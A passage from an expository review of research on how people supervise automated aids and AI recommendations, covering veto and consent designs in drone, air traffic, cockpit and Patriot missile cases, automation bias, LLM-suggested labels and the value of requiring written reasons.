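| Aid right | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Matching pairs without the aid | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Aid wrong | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Matching pairs without the aid | 89% | 2.02 s |

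With an aid that is right nine times in ten, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 92%, slightly better than the people or the aid alone. But correct advice did not make people faster, and when the advice was wrong, the people who still answered correctly took almost half a second longer.

In the model, a recommendation can influence the race by speeding up the answer it favours (excitation) or slowing down the competing answer (inhibition). Excitation could in principle bring an answer to the boundary without any evidence from the aircraft, whereas with inhibition alone the favoured answer would still need evidence of its own.

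Some made-up numbers show why inhibition fits the response times. Suppose an answer needs 100 units of evidence, and that without an aid the correct answer gains 50 units a second and the wrong one 30. The correct answer then takes 2 seconds and the wrong one would take 3.3. Suppose also that a recommendation slows the answer it opposes by 10 units a second. If the advice is right, the wrong answer would take 5 seconds, but the correct one still takes 2. The person is no faster, but the wrong answer is less likely to reach 100 units first by chance. If the advice is wrong, the correct answer gains only 40 units a second and takes 2.5 seconds, so the person is slower. The person also makes more mistakes, because the correct answer's lead over the wrong one shrinks from 1.3 seconds to 0.8.

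Strickland and colleagues fitted the model and found strong inhibition and weak excitation. The average effects were about 10 to 13 times their statistical uncertainty for inhibition and 2 to 3 times for excitation. The aid had little effect on the boundaries, so people were about as cautious with it as without it. In simulations from the fitted model, inhibition produced most of the benefit of right advice and most of the harm of wrong advice.

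These results partly reflect the rewards. Participants could earn a bonus, and wrongly accepting the aid's advice cost them nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it. They did not know the exact figures, but the instructions warned them that accepting wrong advice was much more costly. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people might use an aid differently if following bad advice cost them little.

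People who gained more accuracy from right advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (r = 0.79), so they differed mainly in how much the aid influenced them. Their ratings of trust in the aid were not significantly related to these gains and losses, but with 24 people, the study could have detected only a strong relation.

### When the aid triggers the answer

Whether people use an aid as one source among others or let it trigger the response seems to depend on its reliability. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Loft and colleagues, 2023) compared a 75% reliable aid with a 95% reliable one in the same kind of air traffic task. With the 75% aid, people mainly treated the recommendation as advice and drew little evidence from it directly. With the 95% aid, they treated the recommendation itself as evidence for the recommended answer. The more reliable aid had larger effects, both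 helpful and harmful, on choices and response times. When either aid was wrong, people made more errors than they did without an aid, and they were again slow when they correctly went against its advice.

This time trust was related to how people used the aid's advice. People trusted the 95% aid more, and those who drew evidence more directly from the aid's advice reported more trust. Strickland, Loft and colleagues suggest that trust affects decisions by leading people to draw evidence more directly from the advice. But people could instead have come to trust the aid because they had got used to following it, which would produce the same correlation.

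In both this experiment and Mahoney and Houpt's, some people relied on the 95% aid instead of working out the answer independently. The air traffic participants did this while choosing their own answer, so consent isn't necessary for it. A person can take some evidence from the recommendation and the rest from the aircraft, which would explain why selection can show direct influence without a separate group of very fast responses.

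According to *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026), people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. That rule doesn't explain when consent becomes slow. On Mahoney and Houpt's hard tasks, the 80% aid was more accurate than students working alone (76%), but they still took much longer to judge its recommendations than to select an answer.

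A second task may also change how people use an aid. The 2026 guide reanalyses an experiment by Boag and colleagues in which people judged pairs of aircraft and, in some blocks, also had to press a different key for particular call signs. The aid triggered answers less directly with this extra task, which would make sense because someone who quickly copied the aid could miss the call sign. The data favoured a difference between the blocks by about 15 to 1, but the evidence for any direct triggering was weak even without the extra task, so the finding is tentative.

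### Doubt that appears only in the timing

Decision times can also reveal doubts that people's answers do not. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, had people agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one block and from fellow participants in the other. In the first experiment, the advice was right only about 65% of the time, and the analysis covered 46 people who were not selected for medical training.

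People took 90 ms longer to respond to advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they agreed with it about as often. They also took 125 ms longer when the advice was wrong, whichever source it came from. They accepted 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice, so they were evaluating the images and not just approving the advice.

Van Maanen and colleagues fitted the linear ballistic accumulator and found a higher boundary for AI advice than for human advice, but no difference in drift rates. They interpreted this to mean that people wanted more evidence before responding to the AI but did not treat its advice as less reliable. The pattern held in a second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists. A programming mistake in the first experiment made the AI advice slightly less accurate than the human advice (64% against 67%), but this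 small gap is unlikely to explain the delay.

These people hesitated over the AI's advice but did not reject it more often, so counting rejections would not have revealed this form of second-guessing.

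## What is gained and lost when the system acts unless a person stops it?

A veto saves time because the machine doesn't wait for a person's approval, but wrong actions also go ahead unless somebody stops them in time. In a 2005 simulation with armed drones, people with a veto kept the drones waiting least and scored highest, but they attacked more cancelled targets than people at two of the three other levels of automation. The experiment had only three people per level, so the time saving is better established than the increase in errors.

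### Three kinds of waiting

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, divide the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its supervisor into three parts:

- **Interaction:** the person is dealing with the vehicle but has not yet solved the problem or given the command.
- **Queueing:** the person is busy with another vehicle.
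- **Loss of situation awareness:** the person has not noticed that the vehicle needs anything.

Suppose two drones reach their targets at the same moment, and the person needs eight seconds to check each one and command it to fire. The first drone waits eight seconds, and the second waits sixteen because it spends the first eight in the queue. If a third drone has been circling the wrong target for two minutes without the person realising, that delay comes from a loss of situation awareness.

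A veto removes most of the interaction and queueing time for any action the machine can carry out by itself. A drone that fires on schedule does not wait for a command or keep other drones waiting for the operator. The effect on unnoticed problems is harder to predict. Planned actions no longer depend on anyone's attention, but a person with less to do may follow events less closely and take longer to spot an unplanned problem.

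Waiting also limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. An older formula divides the time a vehicle can safely run alone (N) by the time the person needs to deal with it (I), then adds one. Mitchell and colleagues add queueing (Q) and unnoticed waiting (S) to the time each vehicle takes up:

number of vehicles = N / (I + Q + S) + 1

If a drone can run alone for 90 seconds and needs 30 seconds of attention, the older formula gives four drones per operator. Adding 10 seconds of queueing and 50 seconds of unnoticed waiting lowers the number to two. A veto that cut the attention needed to 10 seconds and eliminated queueing would raise it only to 2.5, because the 50 seconds of unnoticed waiting would remain.

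### Thirty seconds to stop an attack

To test these ideas, Mitchell and colleagues had 12 people supervise four drones on simulated missions against enemy air defences. Nine were Air Force officers or officer cadets. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person flew two half-hour missions, with 19 targets per mission. The quieter mission had 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat or a drone failure, and the busier one had 13. A drone had 30 seconds at each target, 10 for arming its weapon and 20 for firing.

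Each person worked at one of four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** a text table listed deadlines and arrival times, and the person gave every command to arm and fire.
- **Timeline:** the person gave the same commands but saw the schedule as a coloured timeline.
- **Advice:** the timeline also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and the computer recommended deadlines to postpone.
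- **Veto:** the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box with a countdown appeared, and the person could cancel the action there.

The researchers place these at levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of the ten-level scale. They left out level 5, which is consent, so the experiment can't show whether veto is better.

| Measure | Average per mission | Best level | Worst level | Difference between levels |
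|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score (out of 1,000) | 734 | Veto | Advice | p = 0.076 |
| Total waiting | 346 s | Veto | Advice | p = 0.018 |
| Interaction | 82 s | Veto and advice | Manual and timeline | p = 0.003 |
| Queueing | 35 s | Veto and timeline | Manual and advice | p = 0.063 |
| Unnoticed waiting | 264 s | Veto | Advice | p = 0.144 |
| Cancelled targets destroyed | 0.33 | Timeline and advice | Manual and veto | p = 0.878 |

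The averages cover all 24 missions. The three kinds of waiting add up to more than the total because, when two drones wait at the same time, the total counts that time only once.

Only part of veto's score lead in the table is statistically significant. In the busier mission, people with a veto scored significantly higher than people with advice (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than people at the manual or timeline level. In the quieter mission, scores did not differ significantly between levels. People with a veto also waited significantly less in total than people at the manual level (p = 0.022), while the differences from advice (p = 0.053) and the timeline (p = 0.078) just missed the usual threshold for significance.

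In Mitchell and colleagues' study, events waited unnoticed for the least time when people had a veto. The researchers had expected these people to lose track of events about as often as people at the manual level. Their explanation is that everyone was busy, so any relief from routine commands left more time to watch the map.

Unnoticed problems still accounted for most of the waiting time, at 63% in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. These delays were less frequent than the others but much longer. One overloaded participant left a drone circling a target for more than seven minutes, and the drone missed its three remaining targets. The researchers conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however much the vehicles do by themselves.

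Unnoticed waiting also correlated with lower scores (r = −0.89), far more strongly than interaction did (r = −0.26). Part of the stronger correlation comes from the scoring, because the researchers added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target, which also earned no points.

The score's second weakness is that it gives an attack on the wrong people the same weight as one missed target. The penalty for destroying a cancelled target was 45 points before scaling, the value of an average target. A heavier penalty would lower the scores for manual and veto relative to the other two levels. Mitchell and colleagues think the timeline, rather than veto, offered the best balance, because it was at least moderately good on every measure and had no major drawback.

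### Attacks on cancelled targets

During the missions, a red message and a sound sometimes signaled that a target was no longer on the list. These cancellations represented real situations in which an attack would hit civilians or friendly forces. The computer checked only the drone's position and the time, so under veto it would attack the target anyway unless the person intervened.

Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets in total, seven of them in the busier mission. In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues attribute "a greater number of catastrophic events" to veto, but manual had even more, so veto accounted for at most three of the eight.

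The mistakes probably had different causes. At the manual level, people had to fire the weapon themselves, often soon after the cancellation arrived. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that people had settled into a fixed routine of checking each drone and firing on time. Under veto, people seem to have left arming and firing to the computer. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, an article on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that this may have been automation bias.

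But the three people with a veto stopped most of the attacks they should have stopped. They correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. The missions gave them about 15 chances to attack a cancelled target, so if all 13 successes concerned such targets, only about two wrong attacks went through. Only five of the 13 were vetoes in the narrow sense, made through the countdown box. In the other eight, people changed the plan by taking the target off the drone's route, which took more steps but didn't require them to wait for the countdown. The researchers take this as a sign that people understood the situation well.

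The evidence on people's awareness is mixed. Experts rated participants' understanding of the current situation highest under veto, but the ratings partly depended on how long drones waited at targets, which automatic firing shortens whether or not the person is paying attention. Cummings and Mitchell say this result came from participants' answers to questions during the mission, but according to the longer report, the researchers dropped those answers because the answers conflicted with the expert ratings.

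The veto also did not clearly reduce people's mental workload. Although they had fewer commands to give, people with a veto answered questions from a simulated commander about as slowly as people at the manual level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping up with events took more effort when the computer did the firing.

### What three people per level can show

Each person worked at only one level, so differences between the people could explain a difference between levels. One unusually skilled person would supply a third of the data for a level.

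Even a perfect split between two groups of three would be weak evidence. If the level made no difference, all three people with a veto would still outscore all three with advice, or the reverse, one time in ten. The study reaches smaller p-values by assuming that scores follow a particular distribution, but three people per level are too few to check that assumption.

The comparison between quieter and busier missions is more reliable because all 12 people flew both. Interaction time is the best-supported difference between levels. It is also the least surprising, since under veto the computer took over the commands that caused much of this waiting.

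People with a veto sometimes fail to use it, as the wrong attacks show, but we can't tell from these cases how often this happens or whether other levels are safer. If the true error rates were 2 in 15 under veto and 1 in 15 under advice, researchers would need about 310 chances to err per level to be likely to detect the difference, which means more than 60 people per level with five chances each.

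### Why the advice level did worst

Mitchell and colleagues had expected advice to work well, as collaborative systems had in earlier studies. They blame the result on how the computer displayed its predictions. It highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, which led people to rearrange the whole schedule for all four drones when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. Each postponed deadline could delay a drone's later targets, so the new schedule was often worse than the old one. Cummings and Mitchell add that under pressure, people treated distant predictions as if they were as certain as near ones.

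People could not simply move a deadline. They had to request the change, wait five seconds for a reply and try again if the answer was no. The chance of approval depended on how many seconds ahead of the deadline they asked (t):

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Under this formula, a request made 15 minutes ahead has an 86% chance of success, compared with 49% at five minutes and 12% at one minute. Participants did not know the formula, only that early requests had a better chance. Many kept asking until the last moment, and the researchers think these participants overestimated their odds.

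The formula suggests that persistence was less foolish than it seems. If each request had an independent chance of approval, someone who asked every five seconds during the last minute had a 58% chance of getting at least one approval. The main drawback was that the other three drones went without that person's attention for a minute.

We can conclude little about advice in general from this result, because the two levels automated different jobs. People with advice received help with the schedule but still had to give every firing command themselves, whereas the veto applied to arming and firing. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by contrast, the drones offered the same labels in each mode. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the poor result for advice may be specific to their design.

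### Too early or too late

The drone operators received a message identifying the attack to stop, but a supervisor often has to work out from incomplete evidence whether anything is wrong. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), which examined a proposed air traffic control system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions.

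Four experienced controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher worked through an imaginary incident together. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after announcing a climb. Nobody could be sure how high it was or where it would go.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble" and might take up twice as much space as necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would be of little use while the controllers didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. After the group had rejected these options, one controller asked whether they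 had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods describe a dilemma for controllers over when to intervene. Early on, controllers do not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them. That reduces airspace capacity, adds to the controllers' own work and is hard to justify to pilots who see no danger. If they wait, they learn which aircraft matter but have little time left to direct them, and they have to take over while the situation is getting worse.

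A simple calculation shows why waiting for certainty can fail. Let p be the chance that the machine's action is wrong, H the harm it would do, s the share of that harm that the person can still prevent, and C the cost of stopping a correct action. Stopping is worthwhile if:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an error by the machine would do nine times as much harm as a needless stop. While all of that harm can still be prevented, the person should stop the machine if the chance of an error is above 10%. Once only a fifth of the harm can be prevented, the chance has to be above 36%. The person learns more by waiting, but also needs stronger evidence to justify a stop.

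An alarm does not remove the dilemma, because its designers have to decide when it should go off. An early alarm will interrupt people before there is convincing evidence of trouble, while a late one will leave them to take over when the situation is already difficult. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously displays how hard it is working to keep things on track, so that people can look into a problem before they have to take control. They did not test such a display.

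Experience may not help much either. When a controller steps in early and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether an accident would have happened otherwise. Controllers may then wait longer to step in, until a close call makes them cautious again.

This study is evidence that the problem exists, but it can't show how often controllers would act too late, because the group discussed a still picture of a radar screen with no time limit. The claim that training can't remove the dilemma is an argument and was not tested. But the participants were controllers with nearly 14 years of experience on average and a pilot with more, and they still could not agree on when or how to intervene.

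### Slower stopping with an AI as backup

People can be slow to stop even when the signal is obvious. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 people in a task modelled on driving a partly automated car. Bissett explained on the podcast Remaining Human that participants pressed a space bar with a certain force to follow something on a screen, much as drivers press a pedal to hold their speed. When the screen turned red, they had to stop pressing.

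In one condition, participants had sole responsibility for stopping. In the other, the researchers told them that an AI would stop for them most of the time, but not always. When the AI did nothing, people stopped significantly more slowly than when they had sole responsibility, according to the conference abstract *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (2025). Bissett said that nearly everyone showed the effect.

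Simple distraction is an unlikely explanation, because participants had no phone or other task and were still pressing the key when the screen turned red. Bissett and colleagues conclude that sharing control impairs the ability to cancel an action already under way. But the time it takes to stop also includes seeing the signal and moving the hand, so a delay in either could contribute.

Slower stopping does not necessarily make the combined system worse than people alone. For example, if people alone fail to stop in time in 10% of emergencies, and an AI handles 80% of emergencies without them, the combination would do worse only if people failed in more than half of the remaining cases. The experiment measures one drawback of sharing control, which designers would have to weigh against the emergencies that the AI handles.

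This study is also only indirect evidence about vetoes, because participants were stopping their own actions with the AI as a backup. Under a veto, the person is the backup for a machine's action, such as a missile launch or an AI agent's next command. The closest match to the study is a veto over a machine that usually catches its own mistakes, since its supervisor may also come to expect the machine to stop them.

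### The Patriot missile system in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook two friendly fighters, one British and one American, for enemies and shot them down. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* (2005) reported that three crew members died. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces at 18% and called it unacceptable. That figure is consistent with eleven engagements, two of friendly aircraft and nine of Iraqi missiles.

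According to Mitchell and colleagues, crews often ran the Patriot in modes equivalent to level 6, in which a person has limited time to veto an action. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that investigated the system's performance, described how crews operated it as "largely automatic", in a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review. SpaceNews reported that the panel concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets.

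The operators were also poorly prepared to use a veto. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army laboratory's team therefore recommended both more effective human control and more expert crews.

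Requiring consent for each launch might not have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly and that crews could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. An operator asked to approve the launch would have had the same faulty information and possibly only seconds to question it.

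## Why do people consent to recommendations they should refuse?

Requiring consent ensures that a person confirms a proposal, but not that they have judged it. Some people confirm without looking, and others look but miss the problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a planted conflict. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

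### Conflicts in the cockpit

During each descent, the pilots responded to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about route, altitude or speed. The research concerned the future use of data link, a system that sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages. The flight computer can load these messages automatically, so the pilot only has to approve them.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts, where the clearance itself is wrong, from implementation conflicts, where the automation carries out a clearance differently than the pilot expects.

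| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks a regulation or another restriction on the flight | A speed above the legal limit for that altitude |
| Impossible goal | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation does less than expected | Part of the clearance is missing | The computer loads the new route without its altitude limit |
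| Automation does more than expected | The computer makes an extra change | The computer changes the runway and also deletes altitude limits |
| Automation acts in an unexpected way | The method is not what the pilot wanted | The computer plans a much steeper descent |

The altitude and runway examples come from the research, and the other three are made up.

Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of a runway change. When a pilot enters a new runway, the flight computers of the 757 and many other Boeing aircraft delete the altitude restrictions along the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the controller has only moved the flight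 to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and the aircraft may violate them.

A pilot who checks this change will probably look for the new runway on the display and find it there. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft mostly monitor this way, checking particular indications to confirm what they expect. This works reasonably well when the automation omits something the pilot is looking for, but it fails when the automation does something extra, because nothing prompts the pilot to look for it.

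### What people need in order to refuse

To refuse a bad proposal for the right reason, a person needs to see what the machine will do and have time to examine it and a standard to compare it with. In the cockpit, all three were sometimes missing.

The proposal was hard to see even for pilots who looked in the right place. Olson reports that nearly 25% of those who opened the page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed it, and blames a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. The total share who missed the error was probably higher, because this figure leaves out pilots who never opened the page. The flight computer also shows only a small part of its data at once, so pilots have to realise that something needs checking and remember which page it is on.

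Time pressure made detection worse. Olson cites a research review which found that people making hurried decisions use less of the available information and tend to lock on to one strategy. In 1995, for example, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, had accepted an unexpected change of approach and were in a hurry. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered only "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were heading nearly 180 degrees off course, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

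Some conflicts take more knowledge to catch than others. A pilot can reject a "descent" to a higher altitude just by knowing the aircraft's current altitude, but has to know how the computer handles a change of runway to notice deleted restrictions. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts partly to pilots having difficulty predicting what the automation would do, and partly to poor feedback from the automation.

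Automatic loading could weaken even the simpler standard. Pilots whose clearances loaded automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice that the descent was impossible. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to intervene or tried to fix an autopilot they thought was faulty. Automatic loading saved pilots work, but it may also have removed a chance to catch the error, because entering the altitude by hand could have made them think about it.

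More flying experience did not consistently help. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data-link system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. That is plausible, but the study had 30 pilots, so each experience group was small.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who trust controllers would understandably examine their instructions less closely. The result for automation is more surprising, since a suspicious pilot should check more. Perhaps the pilots who understood the automation least also trusted it least, so they doubted the system but had no clear idea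 of what it should have been doing.

A second person's approval may add little for the same reason. Olson notes that a second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in similar ways. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* found that airline pilots strongly prefer automation that needs their consent over automation that acts by itself, mainly because giving consent keeps them in control. But they can use that control only if they notice that something is wrong.

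### When automatic loading helped

An earlier simulation suggests that automatic loading can also make errors easier to catch. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) gave airline pilots a mixture of acceptable and flawed clearances during descents. Pilots detected more of the flawed ones when the computer programmed the clearance than when they programmed it themselves. They did best when the clearance appeared as a picture rather than as text or a spoken message. Hahn and Hansman think that automatic programming reduced mental effort and left pilots free to consider where the clearance would take them.

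The type of error may explain part of the difference. Hahn and Hansman used clearances that led into bad weather, to the wrong destination, to the wrong point for starting the approach, or along an illogical route. These are all mistakes in the clearance itself, and many are easy to see on a map. If the new route runs through a storm, the map shows both the route and the reason to refuse it. A map would be less useful for finding an altitude restriction that the computer had deleted.

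This doesn't fully reconcile the two experiments, because the impossible descent was also a mistake in the clearance, and automatic loading made pilots less likely to notice it. But an altitude is a single number, which a pilot must compare with another number elsewhere in the cockpit. Automatic loading probably helps when the pilot can use the saved effort to look at the right information, and hurts when the pilot would have noticed that information by entering it.

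Hahn and Hansman initially expected that a pilot's ability to catch a bad clearance would depend on how many times the pilot reviewed it, for example by reading it back to the controller and then typing it in. During the experiment, they came to believe that the kind of review mattered more than the number of reviews. A pilot can read back every word of a clearance correctly without considering whether it leads into a storm.

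Their study followed an experiment by Chandra, in which six pilots received 60 flawed clearances between them. Automation and the lack of a readback saved time but may have reduced the pilots' detection of the flaws. The experiment had too few trials to establish a trend, and it changed the display along with the level of automation, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two.

### Labels that are already filled in

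AI systems can fill in an answer before the person has formed one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 people recruited online to label quotes from community conversations, mostly about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York.

Each person read about 20 quotes and chose any labels that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Some people worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4 in a line of text, which is a form of advice. Another group saw the suggested labels already highlighted and could leave or change them, which is close to consent. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

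| How the suggestions appeared | Average time per quote |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.3 s |
| Text | 78.0 s |
| Text that named AI as the source | 78.8 s |
| Labels already highlighted | 66.2 s |

Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would make people faster, but they did not. However, everyone who received suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for some or all of the added time. If the rating took 12 seconds, people with highlighted labels would otherwise have been as fast as people with no suggestions. The rating does not distort the comparison between text and highlighted labels, because both groups gave one. Highlighted labels took about 12 seconds less than text, so consent may have been faster than advice here without being faster than working alone.

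The suggestions strongly affected which labels people chose. The table below shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose for the same quote, by how many of the five had to agree.

| People who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Most of this shift happened even when the suggestions were only text and people had to select every label themselves, so people can adopt the model's answer without having it filled in for them. Highlighting mainly increased unanimous agreement, which reached 38%. Naming AI as the source made little difference to how helpful people found the suggestions.

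Accepted suggestions can change the conclusions of the research that uses them. A majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York quotes without suggestions and to 19 with text suggestions. This moved the label from the least common personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second place.

Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions can also make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 when the researchers treated labels from people who had worked alone as the correct answers, but 0.79 when they used labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

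People who received suggestions on the New York quotes were significantly more confident in their answers and felt that they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on test questions about quotes with a fairly clear answer. These questions were easy, so they would probably not detect a small gain in understanding.

The experiment shows that the suggestions strongly influenced people, but it can't show how often people accepted suggestions they should have refused. The labels were subjective, and people working alone often disagreed about them. Some people who saw the suggestions may have learned from the model what a label was supposed to cover.

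Recommendations can also influence people with more expertise. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi et al., 2024), expert annotators labeled transcripts with and without a language model's suggestions. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time without suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them.

The influence can be useful if the suggestions are good. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students with suggestions labelled posts more accurately and consistently than those without. The students accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and this share barely changed as the work went on. The researchers conclude that the students remained critical. The stable rate is evidence against growing complacency, but it doesn't show that students rejected the right suggestions, because rejecting 30% at random would produce the same rate.

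### Asking for a written reason

To find out whether people refuse the right suggestions, researchers need to know which are flawed. In Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students in a university data science course spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure for a proposal.

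The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three procedures. Sixty-five students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. Another 64 did the same but also had to write a short reason for each decision. The remaining 62 could accept everything at once, reject everything, or choose some. A fault in the interface prevented those who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only their initial choice is usable.

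| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% | – |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% | – |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% | 32% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 s | 123 s | – |
| Median time, other students | 121 s | 297 s | – |

Students who had to give reasons accepted about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions on average. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones, but that increase was not statistically significant. The effects on flawed and sound suggestions differed significantly (p < 0.001), so having to give reasons made students more selective rather than more suspicious of all suggestions.

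Having students decide on each suggestion separately, without giving reasons, seems to have achieved little. About as many of them accepted all eight suggestions as in the batch group, even though that took eight separate choices. If we count accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one as right, someone who accepts everything gets four out of eight. Students who decided separately without giving reasons averaged about 4.6, compared with 5.8 for those who also gave reasons. This count is slightly unfair to the students, because a sound suggestion may not suit what a particular writer wants.

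Excluding students who accepted all eight suggestions, acceptance of flawed suggestions still falls from about 49% to 30%, so the improvement did not come only from students who would otherwise have accepted everything. The difference in how many students accepted everything is uncertain (p = 0.068 compared with separate decisions).

The students who accepted everything spent much less time than the others, like the people who quickly agreed with the bar-sorting aid. Writing reasons did not always stop students from accepting everything. Many of their reasons were short and superficial, and some repeated the same phrase for several suggestions. Common reasons for accepting a flawed suggestion included "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", which could apply to almost any proposal.

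Students also rejected flawed suggestions for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Among those who turned down the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Another common objection was that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 students gave no other reason. Those 18 would presumably have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. By contrast, most students who rejected the illogical interpretation of results identified what was wrong with it.

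This difference may arise because some mistakes have to be checked against an outside standard. A student can find a logical mistake by reading the suggestion carefully, but must know the field or look up the source to recognise an invented theory. Tao and colleagues point out that written reasons may therefore give the most help to students who already know the subject, and could widen the gap between them and other students.

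The students also chose from descriptions of possible changes before GPT-4.1 rewrote the draft, so they approved the changes without seeing the revised text. Even a sound suggestion could have led to a poor revision, much as a correct clearance can go wrong when the flight computer carries it out. Approval prompts for AI agents can have the same weakness if they describe an action without showing all its effects.

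We don't know whether giving reasons improved the proposals, because Tao and colleagues did not assess the revised drafts. Accepting fewer flawed suggestions should have helped, but the improvement could be small if the rejected changes were minor. The experiment also can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time. Adding a group that had to write something unrelated to the decision would help separate the two.

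Among students who did not accept everything, the median time rose by 176 seconds, or about 22 seconds per suggestion. That is roughly three extra minutes for each flawed suggestion they avoided. However, half of the suggestions were flawed, which Tao and colleagues say is far more than current models would normally produce. If only one in ten were flawed and people responded in the same way, they would spend about 37 extra minutes on 100 suggestions and avoid between two and three flawed ones, or about 15 minutes for each one avoided. That might be worthwhile to avoid an invented reference in a published paper, but not an awkward sentence in an email.

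## When does second-guessing help, and when does it hurt?

Second-guessing helps when people correct enough of a recommender's mistakes to make up for the right answers they reject. This is hard with a reliable recommender, because it makes few mistakes and people have many chances to reject a right answer. In several recent studies, people would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation, although a minority did better than the recommender.

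### The break-even rate

In a choice between two options, rejecting one answer means picking the other. An override therefore gains a point if the recommender was wrong and loses one if it was right.

Suppose a recommender gets 920 of 1,000 cases right. A person who overrides half of the 80 wrong answers gains 40 correct answers, but if they also override 5% of the right ones, they lose 46. Their final accuracy is 91.4%, slightly worse than the 92% they would have had by accepting everything.

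The person breaks even when gains and losses are equal. As before, r is the reliability, c is the share of wrong answers that the person corrects, and f is the share of right answers that they spoil:

break-even f = c × (1 − r) / r

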